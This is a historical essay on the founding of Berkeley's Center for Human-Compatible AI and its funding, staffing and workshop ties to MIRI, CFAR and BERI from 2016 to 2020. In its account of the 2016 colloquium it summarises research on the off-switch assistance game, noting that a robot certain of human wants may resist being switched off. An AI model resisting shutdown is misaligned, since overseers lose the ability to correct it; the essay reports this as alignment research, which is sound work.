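# The Center for Human-Compatible AI and its Berkeley neighbors, 2016 to 2020

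## The Berkeley organizations and the founding of CHAI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, with branches at Cornell and the University of Michigan. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened it in August 2016 to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent nonprofit in Berkeley, had the same aim and had been writing about the problem since the early 2000s. A second nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), taught reasoning skills and hoped that some of its students would go on to work on AI. A community of effective altruists and rationalists lived around the two nonprofits, many of whom saw advanced AI as an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's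 prospects.

The new center worked on the same subject as these neighbors and had largely the same funder. Its people were eight professors at three universities, none of them on the staff of MIRI or CFAR.

### MIRI, CFAR and the people around them

MIRI is the oldest of the group. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's account, its original goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had decided that such a machine would not automatically share human values, and the institute changed direction. According to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker that later funded CHAI's launch, the institute then spent several years mostly explaining the problem to other people. It did not make technical research its main work until 2013, when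 it took its present name.

That research was mathematical and rather far from the AI of its day. One of its central topics was logical uncertainty, or how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove, such as the claim that a very distant digit of pi is a 7. MIRI's largest result of 2016, logical induction, is a procedure for doing this. Its inventors compare it to a stock market that no trader can exploit. The same year, MIRI began a second line of work closer to ordinary machine learning.

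MIRI was small, with seven technical research staff and a budget of about $1.75 million in September 2016 (MIRI 2016). MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reported income of $2,285,200 for the year, from 571 donors. Nearly $600,000 of that came from a public fundraiser in the fall, $300,000 from a single donor, Blake Borgeson, and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy gave its $500,000 with unusual reluctance. It had asked eight outside academics and its own technical advisors to review recent MIRI work, and it judged the reviewed output comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year, but still gave the smaller sum, partly because MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in detail, and partly because it doubted that it had found the right reviewers. MIRI had predicted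 that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not the work was good. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists among the reasons a very positive review of the logical induction paper, which had not been written when the first reviewers began.

CFAR did no AI research. It ran workshops meant to help people avoid known cognitive biases and form better mental habits, and its influence on AI came through the people who attended. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012; EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* quotes the nonprofit's website, which gives that year and a Berkeley address. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* traces the legal entity to July 2011, when it was called the Feynman Foundation. MIRI gave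 CFAR substantial support at the start, and Critch later joined MIRI's research team. In July 2016 CFAR received $1,035,000 over two years, again from Open Philanthropy. The funder was mainly interested in the workshops' ability to draw people into effective altruism, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support*. CFAR itself wanted to increase the number of people able to work on AI risk, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support*.

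The effective altruism and rationalist communities overlapped heavily with these organizations and with each other. Effective altruists try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and some of them prioritize existential risk. The rationalists are a social and intellectual circle that grew up around LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009 from his blog posts on reasoning. Open Philanthropy described MIRI as part of the effective altruism community and as outside mainstream academia.

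MIRI's history partly explains why these organizations were in Berkeley. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and within a year the investor Peter Thiel was matching its donations. LessWrong later became a recruiting ground, and many of MIRI's visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. The chance to visit MIRI gave the site's scattered readers a reason to travel to the Bay Area, and CFAR's workshops gave them another. It is less well documented why so many others settled nearby, but technology jobs and friends were probably much of the reason.

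### Russell before the center

Russell's standing did not depend on this community. He joined the Berkeley faculty after a Stanford doctorate in 1986 and once chaired the electrical engineering and computer sciences department, according to Berggruen Institute's *Stuart Russell*. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, used at almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries. But he had read the community's work, and the book's third edition, from December 2009, cites Yudkowsky and mentions "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's early name for AI that is safe for people.

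Two and a half years before CHAI opened, Russell explained why he thought AI researchers ignored long-term risk. His explanation appears in *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), notes published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator out of which Open Philanthropy grew. He said that the subject sounded like science fiction and that its advocates on the fringe of the field usually lacked strong technical credentials. Researchers also took talk of danger as an attack on their work, and attention to distant problems took time from current projects. But he thought the key obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for studying the question. He suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two to create one. Publishing the framework and getting some useful results would take a few years, after which government science funders might pay for a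 full program. He considered earlier government funding conceivable but unlikely.

Russell's formal connection with MIRI began in mid-2015, when he and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, became research advisors. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) announced both appointments in July, within a few weeks of their being made. Selman was later a founding investigator of CHAI, so two of its original eight professors already had a title at MIRI when the center opened.

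The title should not carry much weight. Russell held similar ones at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, whose board he had joined by February 2014, and at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds and promotes AI safety work. MIRI's undated *Our Team* page, from some time after 2020, still lists him under "Spotlighted Advisors", separately from the leadership and research staff. Such advisors offer opinions and lend their reputations. Russell also appeared with MIRI's director, Nate Soares, on a policy panel in Washington in 2015. Neither organization describes his advisory role as giving him authority over MIRI's research or giving MIRI any say at Berkeley.

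MIRI and Russell nearly had a closer arrangement. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, also at UC Berkeley, awarded MIRI $75,000 for a joint project on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, with Russell and a new Berkeley postdoc. They could not fill the post in time, and the project did not go ahead. MIRI mentions this in a footnote, which adds that Russell "subsequently" used a much larger grant to start an institute to study corrigibility and related questions. The footnote does not claim that the failed project led to the institute.

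### The August 2016 grant

CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) announced funding of $5,555,550 over five years on August 29. Along with Russell, the proposal named Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan from computer science at Berkeley and Tom Griffiths from psychology and cognitive science there. The Cornell group consisted of Selman and Joseph Halpern, and the Michigan group consisted of Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja.

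Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* gives the funder's reasons for supporting the center, most of which concern the field more than any particular research. A center would make it easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it, and would let people already working on the subject spend more time on it. A well-funded group at a major university would also "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. Open Philanthropy had looked at how philanthropists built other fields and found that new academic centers were a very common part of that work. Another reason was Russell, who was more focused on AI risks than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority the funder knew.

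CHAI offered almost exactly what Open Philanthropy found missing in MIRI. That summer, the funder complained that MIRI's manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It also worried that MIRI had limited contact with academia and lacked hands-on experience with machine learning. Open Philanthropy did not treat the two as substitutes. It funded both, and valued MIRI's unusual pessimism as a source of variety. But a good part of what it was paying for at CHAI was respectability, and for that the center had to belong visibly to a university.

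The grant covered only part of what Russell had in mind. He estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, while Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year. The Leverhulme Trust was giving him about $1.5 million over ten years, the Future of Life Institute had contributed roughly $340,000 and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency roughly $280,000, but most of this money already had a use or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, but no decision was due until at least some months into 2017. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait because it knew of no other likely source of substantial funding in the near future and understood that Russell would not announce a center without such funding. In 2014 he had expected the framework to come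 first and a government-funded program to follow. Instead, a private funder paid for the program while the framework was, as he told Conn (2016) in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, "in the very early stages".

Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that, in two years, the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of the funder's technical advisors considered reasonably good. The second condition was fairly lenient, because the judges were the funder's own advisors and one favorable opinion was enough.

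The grant page, still online in 2025, gives no result. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) describes a center that had grown considerably by its fourth year, with 9 faculty investigators, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of 5, but a headcount from 2020 doesn't show how much the center spent in 2018. The signs are better for its reputation. CHAI's papers had appeared at the most selective conferences in the field. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years in November 2019 for graduate student and postdoc research. It probably would not have done so if it had lost confidence in CHAI, though the amount is small next to the first grant.

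The center's research starts from an objection to what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. If the objective is slightly wrong, a more capable machine does more damage. Russell gives the example of a social media system that maximizes engagement and pushes its users toward extremes. CHAI proposed machines designed to help people bring about the future they prefer, but initially uncertain what that future is. These machines would treat human behavior as evidence about it. Such a machine has a reason to be cautious and, under some conditions, to let itself be switched off, because the person switching it off may have information about human preferences that it lacks. CHAI formalized this idea as the assistance game.

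### A university center and an independent nonprofit

MIRI welcomed CHAI. Its September 2016 fundraising appeal listed CHAI's launch and a new grant to MIRI among the major developments of the previous three weeks, and MIRI staff helped compile CHAI's first reading list on AI safety. In the same appeal, MIRI described its job as working on whatever in the alignment problem was "a poor fit for mainstream industry and academic groups". On that view the two organizations would divide the work, and the differences between a university center and a nonprofit do favor such a division.

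The difference between CHAI and MIRI was clearest in their approach to peer review. CHAI aimed most of its papers at selective mainstream conferences because, as Russell put it, the new model had to become normal in the field and not stay within a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". Academics also need such papers to get jobs and tenure. MIRI had two papers at a leading AI conference in 2016, but it did not depend on publication. Soares came to regard the time his researchers had spent on write-ups as one of MIRI's main errors of that year, and the institute planned to write fewer papers in 2017. A university group could not easily have made that decision. Because MIRI relied less on peer review, outsiders struggled to judge its work, which is why Open Philanthropy had to commission its own reviews.

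Being part of a university also allowed CHAI to train students. It had roughly 25 doctoral students by 2020, in the same building as the rest of Berkeley's AI laboratory, and its faculty taught graduate courses for credit. Russell and Dragan taught the first, on human-compatible AI, in the spring of 2016, before the center existed. MIRI invited Berkeley graduate students to a seminar at its offices that year, but it could not award degrees. A doctorate helped CHAI's students qualify for faculty positions, where they could train students of their own. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who did much of the early work on assistance games as a doctoral student, had accepted such a position at MIT by 2020.

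Neither body was free of its donors. Gifts were CHAI's primary support, as they were MIRI's, and Open Philanthropy alone supplied over a fifth of MIRI's income in 2016. The difference lies in what else stood behind the researchers. A tenured professor keeps the post when a grant runs out and answers to a department and a university as well as to a funder. MIRI's staff had only MIRI, which answered to its board, to its several hundred donors and to the law on charities. (Having raised more than $2 million in 2016, it had to prepare audited accounts under California rules.)

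Day-to-day operations were easier for MIRI, a nonprofit, than for CHAI. MIRI could create a job, set its terms and offer it to anyone it liked, with or without a doctorate. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen joined its research staff in June 2017 while on leave from a Berkeley doctoral program. New students at CHAI had to be approved by an admissions committee on which the center's professors held only some of the seats. The University of California, Berkeley, was also the legal recipient of Open Philanthropy's grant, so the center had to follow the university's rules when it hired staff and bought equipment. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that started in February 2017, offered university researchers a way around some of the resulting delays.

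## How BERI supplied CHAI with services, staff and money

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had helped found CFAR and worked at MIRI, founded BERI and at first ran it as a volunteer. He wanted researchers to have the kind of help that a technology company gives its staff, from programmers to ergonomic desks, without waiting for a university to arrange it. CHAI was the first group to use the service, and Open Philanthropy was the main funder of this work up to 2020. BERI also made grants to MIRI and CFAR with money from a different donor.

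### From a request to a contractor

A job usually began when a researcher or administrator knew what was needed. According to BERI's 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, they first discussed with BERI whether it could do the job. BERI's executive director then asked his advisors how much good the work would do and whether someone else would do it anyway. If he approved, BERI hired a contractor, typically for a small trial project of about two months before any larger commitment. BERI expected to try several people for some roles and budgeted for the extra trials. The contractor worked on CHAI's tasks, but BERI signed the contract and paid for the work from its donations, so the hiring and payment didn't have to go through the university.

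BERI's first two jobs for CHAI were small. CHAI arranged its first workshop, in 2017, at short notice and outside office hours, when university staff were not available to set it up, so BERI hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston. Gianna Kone, Russell's administrator at Berkeley, wrote that Heston "was able to be there when nobody else could be". Kone thought a regular partner who knew the university's contacts and policies could fill such gaps.

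The second job was the center's website. Smitha Milli, who was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, had built the site and was maintaining it herself. BERI lent CHAI a web developer while the center tried to hire its own through the university. Milli or a colleague could email him a request, and he usually finished it the same day with almost no oversight. She said this left her more time to develop her expertise in AI and AI safety.

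Both testimonials come from a funding request, so praise is to be expected. But the website illustrates the problem BERI meant to solve. CHAI had a grant of more than $5 million and had decided to hire a web developer, but one of its most promising young researchers was doing the job until BERI stepped in.

BERI wanted to do much more, and its proposal listed six roles for CHAI, roughly in order of priority: a machine learning engineer, a generalist for odd jobs, an event coordinator, a typesetter for papers, a Python programmer and an illustrator. The engineer would prepare CHAI's software for public release, reproduce other groups' results in a form that CHAI could use, and turn theoretical algorithms into working programs. A doctoral student could do this work, but it would do little for a career that depends on papers. A contractor hoping for a job in industry would gain more, because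 companies value working products. This is probably BERI's best argument, since it would hold even if the university could hire people quickly.

Under the proposal, the engineers would also help CHAI develop "AI virtual assistant software". Open Philanthropy's later grant announcements do not mention it.

BERI also hoped to improve morale by making researchers feel that someone was going out of their way to help because they believed in the work. With more money, it would have stocked the office with snacks, booked travel and paid for visiting researchers. BERI's *Semi-annual report* (2018) describes a plan to supply personal assistants to people working on existential risk.

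### Open Philanthropy's three grants

BERI had about $50,000 available when it wrote the proposal, including $15,000 in pledges and a $5,000 loan. It asked for enough to operate for a year and a half, because it could not offer contractors a year's work without the money to pay them. Its core operations would cost $162,490, a budget that covered a part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager and a writer. Contractors for CHAI would cost $241,400. BERI also described how it would use another $245,810, partly for researchers outside CHAI.

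Open Philanthropy awarded $403,890 in July 2017, the sum of the first two items. In *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, it described its impression that universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. It valued BERI for providing that support to CHAI, and thought it plausible that other academic institutions would benefit later. About 40% of the requested budget was for BERI itself, which is a high overhead for a service, but a new charity has to pay for bookkeeping and legal compliance before it can hire anyone for a client.

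The next two grants were mainly for engineering. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates the first to January 2019, when BERI received $250,000 to hire machine learning engineers for CHAI. Open Philanthropy had talked to professors and students and concluded that the center could make more progress with more engineering support. In November 2019, BERI received $705,000 over two years, which Open Philanthropy intended for one year of machine learning researchers hired by BERI and two years of other support for CHAI.

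The three grants to BERI total $1,358,890, almost a quarter of the $5,755,550 that Open Philanthropy granted directly to CHAI over the same period, counting from the center's launch. If BERI spent its first grant as planned, at most about $1.2 million of its total was left for CHAI, and the later grants may also have covered some of BERI's costs.

By the end of the period, BERI had gone from giving CHAI emergency help with a website to employing part of its technical staff. The university still employed the people who were earning degrees or preparing for academic careers, while BERI, an outside charity, hired the engineers. Funding had also shifted toward BERI. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy gave BERI about $700,000, compared with the $200,000 it gave CHAI directly.

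It is much harder to say what CHAI got from these engineers. When it announced the grants, Open Philanthropy did not name them or list any software or papers they had produced. CHAI published a good deal in these years, but its output alone can't show which results depended on BERI's staff. Open Philanthropy's decision to continue the funding is some evidence that the first contractors were useful, especially as it had asked the people they worked for. But it had also invested heavily in CHAI, and may have been willing to pay for almost any help the center's professors wanted.

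### Grants to MIRI, CFAR and LessWrong

BERI began making grants in September 2017, seven months after it was incorporated. BERI's largest known donor was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype and now funded work on existential risk. Tallinn gave about $5 million to the grants program in December 2017, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which was compiled from BERI's blog posts and reports. That was twelve times Open Philanthropy's grant of the previous July. BERI was now more a grantmaker than a service for university researchers, by budget.

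Much of the money went to CHAI's neighbors. Rice lists these grants up to March 2018:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | One of the program's first two grants |
| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Year-end fundraiser |
| December 2017 | CFAR | $100,000 | Not specified |
| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | General support, to help buy a permanent venue |
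| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | Development of LessWrong 2.0, the new version of the site |

This comes to $1.2 million in about six months, roughly what Open Philanthropy provided for BERI's work with CHAI in its three grants from 2017 to 2019. The money made the most difference to CFAR. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had granted CFAR about $1 million over two years, and BERI gave CFAR nearly as much in two months, not counting the money for LessWrong. The $200,000 for MIRI was useful but mattered less, because MIRI had raised more than $2 million in 2016. BERI also gave $150,000 to the Future of Life Institute and smaller sums to academic conferences on AI and society.

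In April 2018 BERI announced the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, joined BERI as a volunteer to manage it. According to Rice, the announcement included no specific plans for activities. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of what BERI did for the local community, but it shows how close BERI was to CFAR. Within a few months, BERI had helped CFAR buy a building and had put Salamon in charge of the initiative.

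These grants made BERI, which hired contractors for CHAI, an important donor to MIRI and CFAR, two organizations outside the university. The grants did not give either organization any control over CHAI, and Open Philanthropy had given its own grants for a separate purpose. An outsider could reasonably see everyone BERI supported as part of one community, though a professor who asked BERI for an illustrator did not have to share the others' views.

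BERI gave up most of this role in 2019. *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking* (Griffes, August 2019) quotes BERI's announcement that one or more separate teams or processes would take over the Tallinn-funded grants to organizations. Critch would oversee the change and probably continue advising Tallinn. BERI kept the small grants to individuals that were part of its work with research groups, and had not decided whether to repeat its fall 2018 competition for individual grants.

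The main successor was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Critch established with Tallinn's support. According to the fund, it started with a grant of about $2 million from BERI, money that Tallinn had donated. By early 2020 the new fund had taken over most of BERI's grantmaking, as *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March* explained. CFAR and LessWrong were among the recipients in its first round. In the second half of 2020 the fund recommended that Tallinn give $779,000 to CHAI and $543,000 to MIRI. CHAI's share was to go through the university's foundation, so BERI was no longer an intermediary between Tallinn and the Berkeley organizations he supported.

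### Speed, dependence and overlapping roles

The main argument for BERI is its speed. In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (2022), Sawyer Bernath, who by then ran the charity, gave examples such as hiring a research assistant for a month on two days' notice, paying a contractor abroad or renewing a monthly software subscription. These are inexpensive, but a researcher may give up on them if each one needs a long exchange with a university office. Bernath thought that removing such obstacles improved morale as well as output. BERI could also move money between roles within a collaboration when CHAI's needs changed.

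BERI planned to keep records that would help show how much time its services saved. It would track the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, the hours its contractors worked and how satisfied researchers were, and perhaps estimate the hours saved or interruptions prevented. It would share these records only with funders, in confidence. A public list of refused requests could embarrass the people who made them, but totals would have been less sensitive. Without totals, outsiders have only the testimonials and the funder's decision to renew, and cannot compare BERI with an alternative such as a good administrator hired by the university.

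BERI also proposed a rather generous definition of success. It expected its collaborators to feel satisfied and supported, and considered this a useful proxy to the extent that it trusted its choice of collaborators. Researchers can judge well whether someone fixed their website, but they are less reliable judges of whether free help was the best use of a donor's money, because they don't pay for it.

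Another weakness was that Open Philanthropy paid for both CHAI's launch and most of BERI's early work with CHAI. If it had lost confidence in the center, CHAI could have lost its grant and its contractors together. BERI as a whole relied more on Tallinn. According to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, by July 2022 he had given it over $7 million, Open Philanthropy over $3.3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $1.6 million, and other donors about $5 million. Tallinn's direct gifts alone were about 40% of the total.

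BERI's work with CHAI depended less on Open Philanthropy after 2020. From late 2021 to early 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended four grants for this work totaling $1,297,000, almost as much as Open Philanthropy's three earlier grants combined. All but $250,000 of the money came from Tallinn. He became a second large donor supporting CHAI's contractors, but BERI already relied on him for much of its other work.

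Critch's several jobs raise a separate worry, that he would overrate the groups he knew best and that nobody at BERI was well placed to notice. As BERI's executive director, he decided which requests to accept, while also working full-time as a research scientist at CHAI. Through BERI, he gave other people's money to CFAR, which he had helped found, and to MIRI, where he had worked. He took no salary as BERI's director, and there is no sign that he profited from the grants. Knowing all the organizations may also have made him unusually good at seeing what they needed.

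The question came up again in 2021, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Tallinn give $898,000 to support Critch's own work at CHAI. Critch had established the fund and helped design its method of evaluating grants. The fund says that independent assessors make its recommendations and that the group's membership changes regularly.

BERI addressed ethics and oversight in an October 2017 blog post by Critch about the charity's growth. The post referred to two essays he had written earlier that year on what he called deserving trust. The first used Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor leaves a fortune in one box only for people who will not also take a smaller prize from another. In one version the boxes are transparent, so a player can see the fortune and is tempted to take both prizes, but the predictor never leaves the fortune for people who would do so.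 By analogy, an organization deserves trust if it would behave well even after others have given it money they can no longer take back. In the second essay, Critch wrote that he wanted to know, for himself, that BERI was "operating in a way that is deserving of the implicit trust" of the institutions that had empowered it.

This is a demanding personal standard, but it is less useful as a safeguard because it relies on the judgment of the person whose judgment is in question. BERI took a more practical step in January 2018 by setting up a separate body, the BERI Support Fund, to add oversight of its grants. Rice noted that purpose in the timeline and wrote "(how?)" after it.

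BERI later published more about itself. BERI's *Transparency*, last updated in July 2025, links to its bylaws, which contain a conflict-of-interest policy, and to a code of conduct, tax filings and financial statements. BERI names donors only with their permission. The page lists annual reports from 2020 onward and financial statements for 2017 and from 2019 onward, but no financial statements for 2018, the year of the $800,000 grant to CFAR. These documents make it easier to check where BERI's money went, but BERI had said it would keep private its records of how it chose among requests and how much time it saved.

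### A service for many universities

Bernath took over running BERI in 2020, and Critch later became its volunteer president. The 2017 proposal had suggested that a deputy might eventually replace Critch, who wanted to spend no more than a day a week on management. With the grants to organizations mostly gone, BERI returned to its original purpose. In May 2020 Bernath, posting as sawyer (2020), announced in *BERI seeking new collaborators* that more university groups could apply for its free services. By then BERI had provided over $1 million of support to groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. According to *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, the total had passed $6 million by July 2023, and the universities included Stanford and MIT.

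BERI grew without building a large central office. Its deputy director wrote in *BERI is Hiring*, from about October 2024, that all its employees and contractors, apart from a tiny core staff, worked inside the research groups it supported. She spent 35% of her time on direct support for universities, which included hiring, purchases and reimbursements. BERI had done much the same work for CHAI in 2017.

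CHAI remained a BERI client, and its requests grew. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $1,126,160, probably in February 2022, to help CHAI build its own computing cluster, buy computing resources and hire a part-time system administrator. Open Philanthropy also announced a later grant of $500,000 over two years for CHAI's interns, covering their stipends, software and computing. BERI also worked with people from CHAI in their other roles. Open Philanthropy funded BERI's support for Anca Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley and for a group led by the former CHAI student Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

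By 2026 BERI had supported more than 150 groups and projects and spent over $33 million on its programs since 2017. The Survival and Flourishing Fund last recommended a grant for BERI's collaboration with CHAI, of $631,000, in the first half of 2023. In 2025 and 2026 the fund instead supported BERI's work with another Berkeley center, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. BERI has other donors and may well still be working for CHAI, but it no longer depends on CHAI as its main client.

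## Workshops, internships and community events

Three months before CHAI opened, some of its future members visited MIRI's office for a three-week colloquium. After that, the two groups met mostly at weekend workshops, and they once advertised for interns together. CHAI people also advised newcomers at events run by effective altruists and by CFAR. The center built up its own annual workshop, which by 2019 drew more people than the colloquium had.

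### The summer before the launch

MIRI hosted the colloquium from May 27 to June 17, 2016, together with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University that studied existential risk. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), over 50 people from 25 institutions came for 17 talks and four weekend workshops, but only about 15 attended on an average day. Admission was free, and MIRI provided lunch and dinner. Mondays and Tuesdays had almost no scheduled events, to leave time for conversation.

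MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* lists talks by three of CHAI's eight founding professors. Russell opened the event by arguing that AI needed a fundamental reorientation toward provably beneficial systems. Selman spoke on non-human intelligence. Wellman discussed the algorithms that already did much of the trading on financial markets, and what regulators of other autonomous systems might learn from them.

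The talk closest to MIRI's concerns came from Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell's doctoral student. He asked how to design a useful machine that lets people switch it off, since a machine that immediately switches itself off is safe but does nothing. His answer was a form of the assistance game, played by a human and a robot. If the human acts rationally, the robot accepts being switched off. If the robot is certain what the human wants, and the human makes even slight mistakes, the robot will either resist being switched off or be useless. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors posted the paper on this game in November, after CHAI opened.

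MIRI reported that this talk and Russell's paper on assistance games "inspired lots of interest and discussion". Jan Leike and Tom Everitt, both from the Australian National University, led work on the theory of these games during the colloquium. Russell's group was thus already supplying ideas to MIRI's guests before its center was founded. The busiest of the four workshops was on preference specification, the problem of telling a machine what people want. MIRI's account is fairly credible because it names particular projects, though MIRI had an interest in describing its own event as lively.

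The attendees' main criticism was that the colloquium needed more structure. MIRI decided to make future events shorter and more focused, and it held one that August.

This workshop on machine learning and AI safety ran from August 26 to 28. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists eleven participants, three of them from MIRI and three from UC Berkeley: Hadfield-Menell; Daniel Filan, who also became a CHAI doctoral student; and Paul Christiano, who later went to OpenAI. CHAI launched the day after it ended. The timing was surely a coincidence, because a five-year grant takes longer than a weekend to arrange, but it meant that two of the center's students came to it almost straight from a workshop with Yudkowsky.

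The workshop dealt with problems that researchers could study in the machine learning systems of the day, so a student of Russell's could work on them without first learning MIRI's mathematical logic. One was how to penalize a machine for side effects. Another began from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimizes for it. Participants looked for a formal version that would lead to "mild optimization", in which a system pursues a goal without pushing it to an extreme. MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) adds a third topic, environmental goals, which concern the state of the world and not just what a machine's sensors report.

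But the workshop didn't start a regular exchange. MIRI held two more on machine learning that year, in October and December, and neither participant list includes anyone from UC Berkeley. The 17 participants at the next workshop, in April 2017, included Monica Gates of UC Berkeley, who coauthored one of CHAI's papers on assistance games.

### Interns and other recruits

In February 2017, CHAI and MIRI jointly sought summer research interns (MIRI, 2017), with a March 1 deadline (Future of Life Institute, *MIRI February 2017 Newsletter*, 2017). That June, MIRI's *June 2017 Newsletter* (2017) shared a notice of research jobs at CHAI.

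By 2018 CHAI and MIRI each had an internship program. CHAI gave each intern a research project and a doctoral student as mentor, and aimed to publish the results. Its interns could gain experience in deep reinforcement learning and perhaps a paper for a doctoral application. MIRI's program ran for ten weeks from June through August and focused heavily on "tiling agents", a mathematical problem about when a reasoning system can trust a successor that reasons much as it does. Few other employers wanted the kind of research that MIRI's interns learned.

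The interns met in Berkeley on the weekend of July 20 to 22, 2018. CHAI (2018) named five participants from CHAI (Jordan Alexander, Lawrence Chan, James Drain, Aaron Tucker and Alex Turner), seven from MIRI and one with no affiliation. They discussed the conceptual foundations and open problems of AI safety. MIRI elsewhere reported having six summer interns, so one of its seven participants may have had another role.

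The weekend was the second in a series on approaches to AI alignment. The first, in November 2017, brought together ten researchers to compare MIRI's program with Christiano's. Critch was the only one listed under UC Berkeley. Staff and students of the two organizations also met without the interns. Filan recorded a day in April 2018 when MIRI and CHAI researchers worked on "problems of mutual interest" (CHAI, 2018), though there may have been other such days that went unrecorded.

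Some of CHAI's early interns went on to places other than MIRI. CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019) names nine people from the first two years and gives the next position of two. Beth Barnes went to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Chris Cundy began a doctorate at Stanford's AI laboratory. Centers tend to advertise their best placements, so these two are a poor guide to the other seven, but CHAI did choose a company and a university as its examples. Turner, one of the seven, later shared the AI Alignment Prize with one other winner, according to CHAI. His paper proposed a way to limit a machine's impact. MIRI's August 2016 workshop had included that topic, but Turner did not attend.

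Another of the nine, Matthew Rahtz, said he left with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable". CHAI printed this comment as an endorsement, and Rahtz did not mention MIRI or the surrounding community. His comment suggests the internship could change what a newcomer wanted to work on, which mattered in a field with few established careers.

Two people on MIRI's workshop lists from spring 2017 later worked with CHAI. One of them, Michael Dennis, attended a March weekend on MIRI's mathematical research for people who had not worked with MIRI much before. He was already at UC Berkeley. The workshop may have interested him in AI safety, but he could as easily have come across the subject on campus. He later wrote a paper with Russell and the CHAI student Adam Gleave on how to make apparently reliable AI systems fail.

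Lawrence Chan is a more plausible example of a workshop recruit, though at most the workshop gave him a chance to meet people in Berkeley. He attended the machine learning workshop in April 2017 while at the University of Pennsylvania. Fifteen months later he was with the CHAI group at the interns' weekend, and in 2019 he published a paper with Hadfield-Menell and Dragan about helping people who are unsure of their own preferences. But the joint internship notice had appeared two months before the workshop, and an interest in AI safety could explain both his trip to MIRI and his move to CHAI.

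Chan and Dennis probably then became mentors themselves. CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020) lists a Lawrence and a Michael among the mentors, without surnames. The eight interns that summer worked remotely on subjects such as learning by imitation and defending AI systems against adversaries. Two were Berkeley students, and others came from Harvard and from universities in Hong Kong, Britain and Switzerland.

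CHAI found some of its applicants through the rationalist community. In January 2018 Filan, posting as DanielFilan (2018), advertised the internship on LessWrong in *Research internship position at CHAI*. A moderator wrote that he strongly favored people interning at CHAI, but moved the notice off the front page because of a rule against organizational announcements. Nearly two years later CHAI's assistant director, posting as martinfukui (2019), reminded readers of a deadline in *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15*. He asked them to share the notice because the center also relied on word of mouth. Word of mouth is a cheap way to find motivated people, but it works best for students who already know someone.

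### CHAI's own workshop

According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, CHAI held its first annual workshop on May 5 and 6, 2017, and BERI's event coordinator helped run it. CHAI chose the guests, and the stated purpose was to reorient AI research toward provably beneficial systems, also the subject of Russell's talk at MIRI a year earlier.

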